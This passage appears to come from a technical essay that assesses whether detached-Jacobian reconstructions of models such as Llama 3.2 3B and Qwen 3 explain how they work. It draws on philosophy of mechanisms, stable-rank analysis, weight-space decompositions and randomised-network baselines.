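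A test that rarely finds differences could produce the same result, so the researchers checked their method on small transformers trained to follow two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. The method detected the difference in six models where direct experiments had confirmed that the rules used different components. It could still have missed very small effects in the copying task, and it did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

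These results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues. Both studies found that circuits transfer on sequence copying, the task they share, and the failures in Rai and colleagues' study came from other tasks. The results do raise the question of whether the clusters in GPT-2 and Pythia reflect a real difference, since Franco and colleagues grouped circuits by their structure. The different signals entering head 9.9 are evidence that they do, and Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test for this kind of difference. Moving signals from one family to the other would be a stronger test.

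Similarly, the linear maps (detached Jacobians) of two prompts will practically always differ in their entries, but this alone does not show that the model handled the prompts differently. To find out whether it did, an analyst would have to apply what they learned from one prompt to the other.

### General rules from many local maps

Studying how local maps vary across inputs can reveal more than any single map. In their study of simulated genetic data, Golden and colleagues used averaged Jacobians to recover the effects of single genes. For pairs of genes, they averaged the Jacobians for each combination of variants and inferred how strongly one gene changed the effect of the other.

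A small example shows why this can work. Suppose that a trait follows the rule

$$y = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_1x_2,$$

where each gene has the value 1 or −1. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $2 + 4x_2$, which is 6 when $x_2 = 1$ and −2 when $x_2 = -1$. The average, 2, is the effect of the first gene on its own. Half the difference, 4, is the strength of the interaction. Neither number is visible in the Jacobian of a single individual, but together they make it possible to predict the effect of $x_1$ for any value of $x_2$.

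In Hitchcock and Woodward's terms, the averaged result is deeper than the individual maps. The second gene is a fixed background condition in each individual's map, but becomes a variable when the maps are compared.

The maps in the genetic study were true derivatives. With frozen maps, the answer can depend on what the analyst froze. In the example, freezing $x_2$ in the product gives the correct derivative for $x_1$. The other choices from earlier give different results:

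| Rule for the product | Coefficient of $x_1$ when $x_2 = 1$ | When $x_2 = -1$ | Average | Inferred interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze $x_2$ | 6 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Freeze $x_1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Split evenly | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All three rules reproduce the trait exactly and give the correct average effect. But the coefficient of $x_1$ includes the full interaction, half of it or none, depending on the rule. Averaging can therefore remove some of the arbitrariness of frozen maps and leave the rest. Whether this happens in a language model is an open question. A language model also has no equivalent of a complete set of gene combinations, so the analyst has to choose which prompts to average over.

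### One matrix for many subjects

Another approach looks for a matrix that works on many inputs from the start. In "Rome is the capital of", Rome is the subject and the remaining words express a relation. If the relation is linear, one matrix turns the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the subject followed by the relation. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, express the condition, in simplified form, as

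$$f(s, q) = A_q\, f(s) + a_q \quad \text{for every subject } s.$$

Here $f$ gives the vector from which the model calculates its next-token scores, $s$ is the subject and $q$ is the text of the relation. The equation has to hold only for the part of the vector that affects the relevant answers. The idea dates to Paccanaro and Hinton (2001), and Marconato and colleagues credit Hernandez and colleagues (2024) with evidence of it in the hidden layers of language models.

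Golden computes the matrix $J^+(x^*)$ after choosing the prompt, so it can always fit. The matrix $A_q$ has to work for every subject, and nothing in the algebra of a transformer guarantees that such a matrix exists. If an analyst fits $A_q$ on Rome and some other capitals and it then gives the right answer for Paris, that is evidence of a pattern in the model. The matrix also predicts how the answer changes when the subject is replaced. However, decoding the answer correctly does not show that the model itself uses this route. Showing that would require changing the subject's representation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

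Marconato and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of linearity holds in either all or none of the models that assign the same probabilities to every next token. This is because the parts of two such models' vectors that affect the probabilities differ only by an invertible linear transformation, so a relation that is linear in one model is also linear in the other. The theorem does not establish which relations are linear in any actual model. It also applies only to models with identical probabilities, while separately trained models agree only approximately.

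Networks that compute the same function can have different detached Jacobians. One network might compute a product by using $x_1$ as the gate for $x_2$, and another by using $x_2$ as the gate for $x_1$. Their outputs would match on every input, but freezing the gate would produce different maps. A linear relation, by contrast, holds for all models with the same behaviour, so we cannot use it to tell which of several possible mechanisms a particular model uses. A detached Jacobian does depend on the mechanism, but it also depends partly on the analyst's choices.

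### The argument that features must keep one direction

The search for general rules would be easier if a concept had the same direction in a model's vectors in every prompt. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture of transformers makes this necessary. The matrix that turns the final vector into scores is the same for every prompt, and so are the matrices that determine what information each attention head moves. If such a fixed matrix has to read a feature out of the vector in every context, the feature must lie in a fixed subspace. In the simplest case, the subspace is a single direction, and the vector in context $c$ is

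$$h(c) = \alpha(c)\, d + \eta(c),$$

where $d$ is the direction of the feature and $\eta(c)$ is everything at right angles to it. Only the amount, $\alpha(c)$, changes with the context. For example, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" should share a direction.

Saurez, Lee and Har define a communicable feature as one whose value a single linear readout recovers in all contexts. The conclusion that such a feature has a fixed direction follows almost immediately from this definition, because the readout's weights pick out that direction. It is still an open question which features are communicable in this sense, and the model's fixed output matrix does not settle it. Feed-forward networks can also read vectors nonlinearly, so a feature that only they use need not have a fixed direction.

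Their experiments give the idea some support. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In some runs the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a separate linear readout reached only about 20%. In others the model found a more orderly solution, and the linear readout succeeded too. So a model with a nonlinear output layer can do without linearly readable features, but this does not prove that a linear output layer forces every meaningful feature to be linearly readable.

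Saurez and colleagues also compared the vectors for names such as "France" with those for indirect descriptions in Llama 3 8B. Across four sets of concepts, the name's vector was closer to those for descriptions of the same concept than to those for descriptions of other concepts in 86.0% to 97.6% of attention heads. This is good evidence that the directions overlap across contexts, but it doesn't show that they are the same.

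Golden's project would be more manageable if the matrices for different prompts combined the same directions in different amounts, because an analyst would not have to start again with each prompt. But predicting an output would still require a rule for computing the amounts, $\alpha(c)$, from the context, and that rule would contain the nonlinear part of the model.

### Matching the range to the claim

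The range of inputs an explanation must cover depends on the question it answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe a scientist who wants to reduce the number of pulmonary embolisms (blockages in the arteries of the lungs) and so needs a broad generalisation, such as that blood clots cause them. A doctor who wants to know whether one pregnant patient is at risk needs to know the exact circumstances in which pregnancy leads to an embolism. Similarly, someone who asks why Llama continued one sentence with "most" may be satisfied with an explanation that covers a few alternatives to that sentence, but a claim about how Llama completes sentences about places must cover many more sentences.

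The wording of a claim usually implies a range:

| Claim | Range it needs |
|---|---|
| With attention, gates and denominators held fixed, "Marin" contributed this vector to the output | Changes to the embeddings of one prompt, with those factors held fixed |
| The model answered "most" because the place was Marin | Other places in the same sentence, with the model running freely |
| Head 9.9 finds the second name in a pair | Other names and wordings in that order, and a correct prediction for the reversed order |
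| This circuit chooses between the two names | Every version of the task that the claim includes |
| The model represents France by one direction | All contexts that refer to France, directly or indirectly |

A detached Jacobian is enough evidence for the claim in the top row. For the claims in the other rows, a researcher has to show that something learned from one set of prompts also holds for another. Testing a rule on the same prompts used to fit it would repeat the problem of exact reconstruction in a milder form, because a flexible enough rule can match any finite set of outputs.

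For the prompt about the bridge, such a test could use 100 sentences that differ only in the name of the place:

1. Compute the detached Jacobians for 80 of them. For Llama 3.2 3B, this would take less than a quarter of an hour.
2. Fit a simple rule that predicts the leading directions of the matrices, and their strengths, from the embedding of the place name.
3. For each of the 20 remaining places, use the rule to predict the output before running the model.
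4. Make changes that the explanation says should matter and changes that it says should not, such as replacing "bridge" with "road", and predict their effects too.
5. Run the model and compare the predicted changes with the real ones.

The test should also include a rule that predicts the output from the place name's embedding without using any matrices. If the matrix-based rule predicted outputs for new places better, the matrices would contain reusable information about how the model handles such sentences. If the two rules did equally well, the 80 sets of matrices would have added nothing to the prediction.

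## Whether the map describes parts, activities and organisation

A rule could predict a model's output for every new place name and still misdescribe how the model produces it, just as one alphabetising program can predict the output of another that works differently. Philosophers who study mechanisms therefore also ask for a correct account of the system's parts, what they do and how they are organised.

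### What mechanists require

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". One of its examples is how a nerve cell takes in sodium when it fires. A change in voltage pushes on a positively charged coil in a channel protein. The coil turns and opens a pore, and sodium ions flow through it into the cell. The coil, the pore and the ions are entities, while pushing, turning and flowing are activities. The organisation is where the entities sit and the order in which they act.

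A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between the start and the finish. If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity is. Machamer and colleagues call it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only by its entities, inputs, outputs and changes of state.

Their account is lenient in two ways that help Golden. A description may stop at parts that researchers in a field consider unproblematic, as biologists stop at chemical bonds rather than going on to quantum physics. It may also cover very few cases. Some RNA viruses make proteins through different steps from most species, but those steps still form a mechanism. So describing only one prompt does not by itself disqualify a map.

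### Testing whether a part belongs

Many parts of a worm play no role in how it backs away from a tap on the head. In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for identifying the parts that belong to a mechanism. A part belongs if changing what it does changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes what the part does.

Critics objected to the second half. The worm's movement is made up of what its parts do, so nobody can change the movement first and then wait for an effect on the parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, respond by treating the behaviour as a process that runs from an input, the tap, to an output, the retreat. Three experiments then show that a neuron belongs to the process:

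1. Tap the worm while preventing the neuron from firing, and check that the retreat fails or changes.
2. Stimulate the neuron without a tap, and check that the worm retreats.
3. Tap the worm, and check that the neuron fires as the worm retreats.

The neuron's activity must also match across the experiments. For example, overstimulating a neuron can kill it, but a gentle tap never stimulates it that much, so we learn nothing about the retreat from its death.

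Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the new test finds only intermediate causes and gives no way to rule a part out. Craver and his co-authors accept that a part can fail the first experiment and still belong to the mechanism. For example, removing one kidney may change nothing because the other takes over. These disputes matter less for a language model, where finding the intermediate causes would already be an achievement.

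The same experiments can easily be run on an attention head with the prompt about the bridge out of Marin. A researcher can replace the head's output with an average value and see whether Llama still answers "most", insert the head's output from this prompt into a run on another prompt, and record how the head's output differs between prompts. Golden's steering experiment resembles the second of these, but it inserts the product of one prompt's matrices and another prompt's embeddings. If the layer does not produce similar vectors on ordinary text, the matching condition fails, and the result does not show what the layer normally does.

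### The end-to-end matrix

Golden's main formula gives one matrix per token, which maps the embedding to the output. Multiplying the steps together hides the individual steps. Suppose one network doubles a number and then triples it, while another triples it and then doubles it. Both have an end-to-end coefficient of 6, so we can't tell from the coefficient that adding 1 to the intermediate value raises the output by 3 in the first network and by 2 in the second.

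Only the embeddings are left to intervene on. Golden splits each matrix into pairs of directions, one that the matrix reads from the embedding and one that it writes to the output. These pairs are not parts of Llama, because no single component reads the first direction and writes the second. Each pair summarises the combined effect of 28 layers, and a researcher cannot switch it off inside the model as they could an attention head.

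The map also provides no part that an analyst could find again on the next prompt, because the matrix for "bridge" and its directions change when any other word changes. An analyst can measure how similar the new directions are to the old ones, but different steps could still produce similar directions.

### Layers, attention and feed-forward modules

Golden also computes a matrix for each layer, and for the attention and feed-forward modules within it. For a prompt with a single token, the matrix up to layer $k$ is simply the product of the layers' own matrices:

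$$W_{0\to k} = W_k \cdots W_1 W_0.$$

Longer prompts add terms for information that moves between tokens.

This version describes some of the organisation. Suppose that a vector has one entry, $x$, and passes through two modules, which add 0.5 and 0.2 times what they receive. The output is

$$(1 + 0.2)(1 + 0.5)\,x = (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1)\,x = 1.8x.$$

The four terms correspond to the four routes through the network: past both modules, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. If a researcher removes the first module, both routes through it disappear, so the map predicts an output of $1.2x$. The researcher could not work this out from the end-to-end coefficient of 1.8 alone.

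The modules are also the same parts on every prompt. Layer 12's attention module has the same learned weights whether the text is about Marin or Brooklyn. But its matrix in Golden's map changes with the prompt, so the matrix describes what the module did on that prompt.

Even that description is incomplete. Golden's matrices fully describe how an attention head moves information, but they omit the comparisons that determine its attention weights and contain only the results. In Machamer and colleagues' terms, the arrow from the prompt to the attention weights is missing. The model computes these weights during the process, from the prompt that the explanation cites. This weakens a possible defence that the weights are set-up conditions, like the position of the coil, which is in place before the nerve cell fires.

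The missing activities also affect what we can learn about organisation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates three findings: that a part matters, what it does, and how its work depends on other parts. It illustrates the third with a study of mice preparing to move. Activity in the brain's planning area soon recovered when researchers briefly silenced one side, but did not recover in time when they silenced both. This suggested that either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

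Researchers could use the same method to silence two attention heads, first separately and then together, to test whether one makes up for the loss of the other. A map with frozen attention cannot show this.

### Learned features

The learned features in Anthropic's local replacement model are finer candidate parts than whole modules. A researcher can suppress the features for "Digital" without suppressing those for "Analytics". Each feature has the same definition on every prompt, but the prompt determines whether it is active and how strongly it affects other features.

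The features may not be parts of the original model, because they belong to a second network that researchers trained to imitate it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes the features hard to relate to the original model's weights. According to Hu and colleagues, individual features may also change when the second network is retrained, even when the larger subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

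Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, because a part at one level has its own mechanism at the next. They suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is a good reason to accept both modules and features. It is a weaker reason to accept more than one choice of which factor to freeze in SwiGLU, because those choices describe the same unit at the same level and make conflicting predictions about it.

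### What "mechanistic" means in interpretability research

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. Philosophers have also mostly avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*.

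In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". The two cultural uses refer to the work of one research community and to interpretability research in general. The broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals, so all three versions of the map qualify. The narrow technical use requires causal mechanisms that explain at least part of the change from input to output through the model's intermediate representations. This excludes the end-to-end matrix, which has no intermediate steps.

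Some researchers want a complete causal pathway from input to output. The well-known explanation of induction heads does not meet this standard. These heads help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what came after it, but the explanation does not cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern. Golden's layer-by-layer map does cover every layer, but it omits each attention head's search for where to attend, which is what makes induction heads interesting.

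Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to separate the study of circuits from saliency methods, which use derivatives to show which parts of an input matter to the output. Golden's end-to-end matrices are modified derivatives of the output with respect to the input, so they are closer to saliency methods than to the study of circuits.

### Four criteria for a mechanistic explanation

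Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a more demanding definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, requiring an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers the network itself, not the surrounding software that samples words or calls tools. Golden's map meets this criterion. Like every model-level explanation, it leaves out the sampling rule, which also affects the word a user sees.

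An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the model. Golden builds the map from the model's own weights and from attention weights and gate values that really occurred, which supports calling the map ontic. But the model never stores or applies the end-to-end matrix, and an analyst who froze the other factor in SwiGLU would get a different matrix from the same weights and input. The case for calling the map ontic is strongest for the layer-by-layer version, because its modules exist whatever the analyst freezes.

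A causal-mechanistic explanation must give a continuous chain of causes from start to finish. The best argument for the layer-by-layer map is that it reproduces every intermediate vector. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as a close match between the explanation's intermediate activations and the model's, over some set of inputs. Golden's map matches the model's activations almost perfectly on a single prompt.

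But a chain of rank-one matrices would also match the intermediate values, so matching them does not show that the steps between them are right. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adds that faithfulness requires breaking the model down into meaningful components, which would exclude the rank-one chain. Golden's map does better than that chain because its steps use the model's weights, but it still leaves out the causes of the attention weights and gates.

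The last criterion, falsifiability, requires testable predictions. Golden's reconstruction does not meet this criterion because it cannot fail on any prompt if the code is correct. The map can still suggest claims that could fail. For example, if a direction that decodes to "highway" in a middle layer matters to the answer, removing it from the model should change the answer. But a researcher would have to test that claim on the model itself, and the reconstruction would be just as exact if the claim were false.

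### Explanatory virtues

Two explanations can both seem to meet such criteria and still conflict, as when two groups of researchers gave incompatible accounts of how the same model performed a task. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes choosing between explanations by their virtues, which include accuracy, simplicity, unification and consistency. It gives special weight to simplicity, fruitfulness (success on new data) and being hard to vary.

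The map does badly on simplicity if we count the numbers it contains. For an eight-token prompt, Llama's matrices contain about 75.5 million entries and reproduce an output of only 3,072 numbers. Keeping only the strongest pair of directions in each matrix would still take about 49,000 numbers, and the reconstruction would no longer be exact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure an explanation's length relative to background knowledge, so a defender could treat the model as known and specify the map in one line as "the detached Jacobian at this prompt". But if the model is known, the output can also be specified in one line, as "what the model gives on this prompt".

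An explanation is hard to vary if small changes would make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score this as

$$\text{hv}(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\text{Acc}$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k$ is its complexity. A hard-to-vary explanation sits at a local peak of this score. For one prompt, the rank-one map is as accurate as the detached Jacobian and much simpler, so it scores higher. That is the wrong ranking if we want to know how the model works. The score becomes useful only when the data include something that the rank-one map gets wrong, such as the effects of interventions or the outputs for other prompts. Success on other prompts is also what fruitfulness measures.

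### Parts that stay in the weights

A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so parts found in them would not have to be recomputed. Bushnaq and colleagues look for such parts by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each piece reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes another, $U_c$. It has rank one, like the uninformative map above, but the analyst chooses it once for all inputs. Which pieces the model needs depends on the prompt.

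There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, so showing that the pieces add up to the original weights proves no more than exact reconstruction does. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also require the pieces to be simple and each input to need as few of them as possible. In addition, removing any combination of the pieces that an input does not need should leave the output largely unchanged. During training, an algorithm searches for the removals that would change the output most, which makes this last requirement much harder to meet by accident.

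They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, developed a version that needs less computation because it recovers only the pieces involved in processing chosen inputs. They tried it on the same model with two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Decomposing the model for both prompts together gave 77 pieces. Of these, 69 were close matches to pieces found by decomposing the model for each prompt separately: 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 only the pandas one, and 32 both.

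The 32 shared pieces are individual parts that a researcher can identify on one prompt and find again on another. Golden's matrices do not supply such parts. However, the two prompts differ in only one word, so the result does not show how many parts very different prompts would share.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. In a larger, 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed the pieces specific to one prompt. The model lost that completion but behaved almost identically on other text. They then swapped the directions that pieces specific to numpy and pandas write, without changing the directions those pieces read. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", with little effect on most other text. They tried the swap on only two pairs of pieces, chosen in advance. The swap tests what a piece does as well as whether it matters, because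 the swap's predicted effect depends on which direction the piece reads and which it writes.

These parts may not be unique either. When researchers decomposed the whole four-layer model twice from different random starting points, the best-matching parts had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. The targeted decompositions matched each other much more closely. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that the method could miss a mechanism if the model has a backup for it, that short memorised phrases are easy cases, and that even their larger model is tiny by current standards.

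Identifying parts in the weights could make Golden's maps more informative. Splitting an attention head's matrix $W_V$ into pieces would divide the head's contribution among parts that exist on every prompt, although it would not explain the attention weight that multiplies that contribution. Bushnaq and colleagues also split the matrices that compute the attention scores. In one early layer, they found a piece that responds to certain forms of verbs such as "is", and a second piece that works with the first to detect the word "it" followed by such a verb.

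## Which claims about language models the maps support

Golden uses the maps to draw conclusions about how language models work, but the evidence for these conclusions is weaker than the evidence for the reconstruction. Golden partly acknowledges this by presenting the method as a complement to other interpretability methods and noting that the analysis covers "a limited range of examples". Readers may also infer things that Golden does not claim, such as that a word had no influence or that a model is safe.

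### The output is a sum of contributions from the tokens

For the prompt about the bridge out of Marin, the map splits Llama's output embedding into one vector per token, and these vectors add up to that embedding. The reconstruction is enough to establish this claim about a single prompt. The only counterfactual the claim covers is how the output would change if a token's embedding changed while the attention weights, gates and denominators stayed the same.

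An analyst can also split the score of a single word. The model computes this score by multiplying the output embedding by a row $w$ of its final matrix, so

$$w^\top y^* = \sum_i w^\top J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^*.$$

Llama's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a large contribution to the score of "most" does not by itself explain why Llama predicted "most". Suppose "Marin" adds 5 to the scores of both "most" and "only", while "bridge" adds 2 to "most" and nothing to "only". "Marin" contributes more to the score of "most", but "bridge" alone raises that score relative to the score of "only".

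A token's contribution also includes effects of other tokens. In Golden's results for Qwen 3 14B, the strongest output direction of the matrix for "The", the first word of the prompt, decodes at layer 28 to "bridge", "longest", "largest" and "busiest". The model could not have stored anything about a bridge at that position, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The later words can affect this matrix only through the frozen factors. The content of "The" passes through attention weights and gates that "bridge" helped to set before it reaches the end of the prompt.

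The same problem affects the marker token that begins every Llama input. Golden reports that this token's matrix has the largest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix amplifies its input. But the token's embedding is the same in every prompt, so the embedding cannot explain why two prompts get different answers. Any prompt-specific part of the token's contribution comes from the frozen factors.

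To claim that Llama answered "most" because of the word "bridge", an analyst would need to swap tokens and rerun the model with nothing frozen, and to check that the tokens' contributions keep the same order when different factors are frozen.

### Language models work in very low-dimensional subspaces

Golden breaks each token's matrix into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition:

$$J_i^+ = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots$$

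Each term measures how much of the embedding lies along the input direction $v_k$, multiplies that amount by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along the output direction $u_k$. The singular values run from largest to smallest. Their stable rank is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank of a Llama 3.2 3B matrix can range from 1, if the matrix has only one active direction, to 3,072, if it amplifies all its directions equally.

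Golden found that the stable rank for the first token, averaged over 100 short phrases, was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.01 means that the squares of all the singular values except the largest add up to 1% of the largest value's square. For later tokens, Qwen's stable ranks were higher than Llama's. Golden concludes that a few directions can approximate the entire computation, and that language models "operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces".

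A matrix of rank one can always reconstruct the output, so the existence of a low-rank map is not evidence about the model. The low stable rank of the detached Jacobian is more informative, because reconstructing the output does not require it. But it does not guarantee that the strongest direction produces most of the output. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first entry of a vector by 10 and the second by 1 has a stable rank of (100 + 1)/100 = 1.01, the same as Qwen's average. It maps the input (0.1, 5) to (1, 5), but keeping only the strongest direction gives (1, 0). The error is 98% of the length of the output.

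Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* for ordinary Jacobians averaged over many prompts. The singular values of the average Jacobian do not determine how much of the variation in the model's activations lies along that Jacobian's leading directions. For the detached Jacobian, the direct test would be to keep only the strongest 1, 2, 5 or 20 directions per token and report the reconstruction error and whether the predicted word stays the same.

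The claim about language models also covers many prompts, whereas each stable rank describes one token in one prompt. If 100 prompts each used a different direction, every matrix could have a stable rank of 1 and the model would still use 100 dimensions. Averaging the matrices would not resolve this, because the average can have a different stable rank from the individual matrices. For example, suppose one matrix keeps only the first entry of a two-entry vector and another keeps only the second. Each has a stable rank of 1, but their average is half the identity matrix, which has a stable rank of 2. Ostrow and colleagues found visible differences between the singular values of individual and average Jacobians in four open models. An analyst could instead collect the leading directions from many prompts and count how many dimensions they span together.

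#### Low rank without training

Depth alone can produce a low stable rank. Ostrow and colleagues describe a direction as growing by a factor of $e^{T\chi}$ over $T$ layers, where $\chi$ is its average growth rate per layer, so small differences in $\chi$ become large ratios. If every layer multiplies one direction by 1.2 and another by 1, each layer has a stable rank of 1.69, but after 28 layers the first direction has been amplified about 165 times as much as the second, and the stable rank is 1.00004. Real layers do not all amplify the same directions, but the example shows that a nearly one-dimensional cumulative map can come from layers that are not themselves one-dimensional. Golden's results for Llama 3.2 3B partly fit this pattern. The stable rank of the cumulative map falls steadily with depth, while that of the individual layers' matrices has a large peak near the end.

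Untrained transformers have other low-rank properties. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the activations of a newly initialised transformer have a low stable rank in every layer. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that widely used models such as BERT suffer from rank collapse at initialisation, where the vectors for different tokens become nearly parallel. These results are about activations, not Golden's matrices, so they do not show that an untrained Llama would also have stable ranks close to 1, but they make it important to check.

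The stable rank can also depend on what the analyst freezes. Suppose that a gate $s^\top x$ scales a whole vector, so that $y = (s^\top x)\,x$. With $s = (1, 1)$ and $x = (1, 2)$, the gate is 3 and the output is (3, 6). Freezing the gate gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{while freezing the vector gives}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices turn (1, 2) into (3, 6), but the first has a stable rank of 2 and the second a stable rank of 1. Golden reports no comparison with untrained networks. That comparison, and one between different choices of frozen factors, would show how much of the low rank comes from what the models learned.

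### The singular vectors reveal concepts

To decode an input direction $v_k$ into words, Golden finds the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it. To decode an output direction $u_k$, Golden multiplies it by the model's final matrix, as if it were an output embedding, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In Llama 3.2 3B, the input directions for the Marin prompt decode to variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that Golden describes as not clearly related to the prompt. The output directions decode to possible continuations, such as "most" and "first".

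Golden also decodes the map from the embeddings to the output of each layer. The table shows some of the leading words for the strongest output direction in Qwen 3 14B, for the first three tokens of the prompt. The model's answer was "only".

| Layer | "The" | "bridge" | "out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | largest, most, first, longest | bridge, bridges, gateway | hardest, exit, easiest, first |
| 28 | bridge, longest, largest, first | bridge, bridges | highway, exit, bottleneck, road |
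| 31 | bridge, most, only, last | bridge, bridges | only, last, highway, first |
| 33 | only, first, last, most | bridge, bridges | only, last, first, key |

Golden reports that readable concepts emerge clearly by layer 25. In Llama 3.2 3B, the leading directions start turning at layer 11 of 28 towards those of the final layer, but the word "only" does not emerge in the top direction until layer 19. Golden compares the change to a phase change in the representation.

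Part of this change may come from the decoding. The model's final matrix fits the vectors that the last layer produces, and earlier layers may represent the same concepts along other directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which was developed to correct for such differences. The lens averages ordinary Jacobians over 1,000 prompts to estimate how activations at each layer tend to affect later words. It finds meaningful words in some layers where applying the final matrix directly does not, though its results are also mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model.

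The words support a modest claim, since "exit" and "highway" fit a sentence about a bridge out of a place, and it would be surprising for them to appear so prominently by accident. Other lists are harder to interpret. The third direction for "out" decodes to "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Kuwait" at layer 28, and to "Kuwait", "Nile", "Edmonton", "Saskatchewan" and "Tulsa" at layer 33. Golden describes the final layer's places as locations with notable bridges. That may be right, but the vocabulary contains thousands of places, and someone who already knows the prompt can often find a theme in whichever ones appear.

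An analyst could run a blind test by taking the word lists from 100 prompts, removing words that appear in the prompt or the answer, and asking people to match each list to its prompt. Guessing would give about one correct match on average. The analyst should also choose the signs of the directions beforehand, because reversing both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the matrix the same but turns the highest-scoring words into the lowest-scoring ones. One option is the sign that makes $v_k^\top x$ positive, so that $u_k$ points the way the token pushed the output.

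#### From a readable word to a cause

Even if people could match the lists to the prompts, that would not show whether the model used the concept of a highway to choose "only". Finding out requires weakening or removing the highway direction in the model, and Golden's steering pilot did not test individual decoded words.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports tests of this kind. The researchers asked models questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the nationality of the composer of Swan Lake. In one experiment, they used a variant of their method that can represent multi-token names. Replacing the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". On multi-step questions, removing a Jacobian lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction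 from either of two older decoding methods.

Freezing attention while computing the Jacobians did not change the qualitative results, and in some cases it increased the causal effect. This is encouraging for Golden's approach, though the lens differs in other ways. The lens averages Jacobians over prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with how it uses that concept in context. A word decoded from one detached Jacobian could therefore reflect either.

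The lens was also the worst of the three methods at predicting the model's next word, even though its directions had the largest causal effects. So finding the predicted word, "only", in a decoded list is weak evidence that the list shows how the model arrived at that word.

### What randomised networks show about explanations

A simple way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used this test on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's answer. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the network's weights.

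*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places this result among many similar ones. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond. The paper reproduces the problem with a randomly initialised BERT, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the network's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on them did better than chance.

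Correcting for the many comparisons would remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to attribute to chance, because even random weights preserve some information about the words in a sentence. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with a randomised one, not only with chance. It also suggests more specific comparisons, such as randomising one block of the network at a time or using a partly trained version.

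Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made such a comparison using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to break activations into features, with only a few active at a time. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used that explanation to judge where the feature was active.

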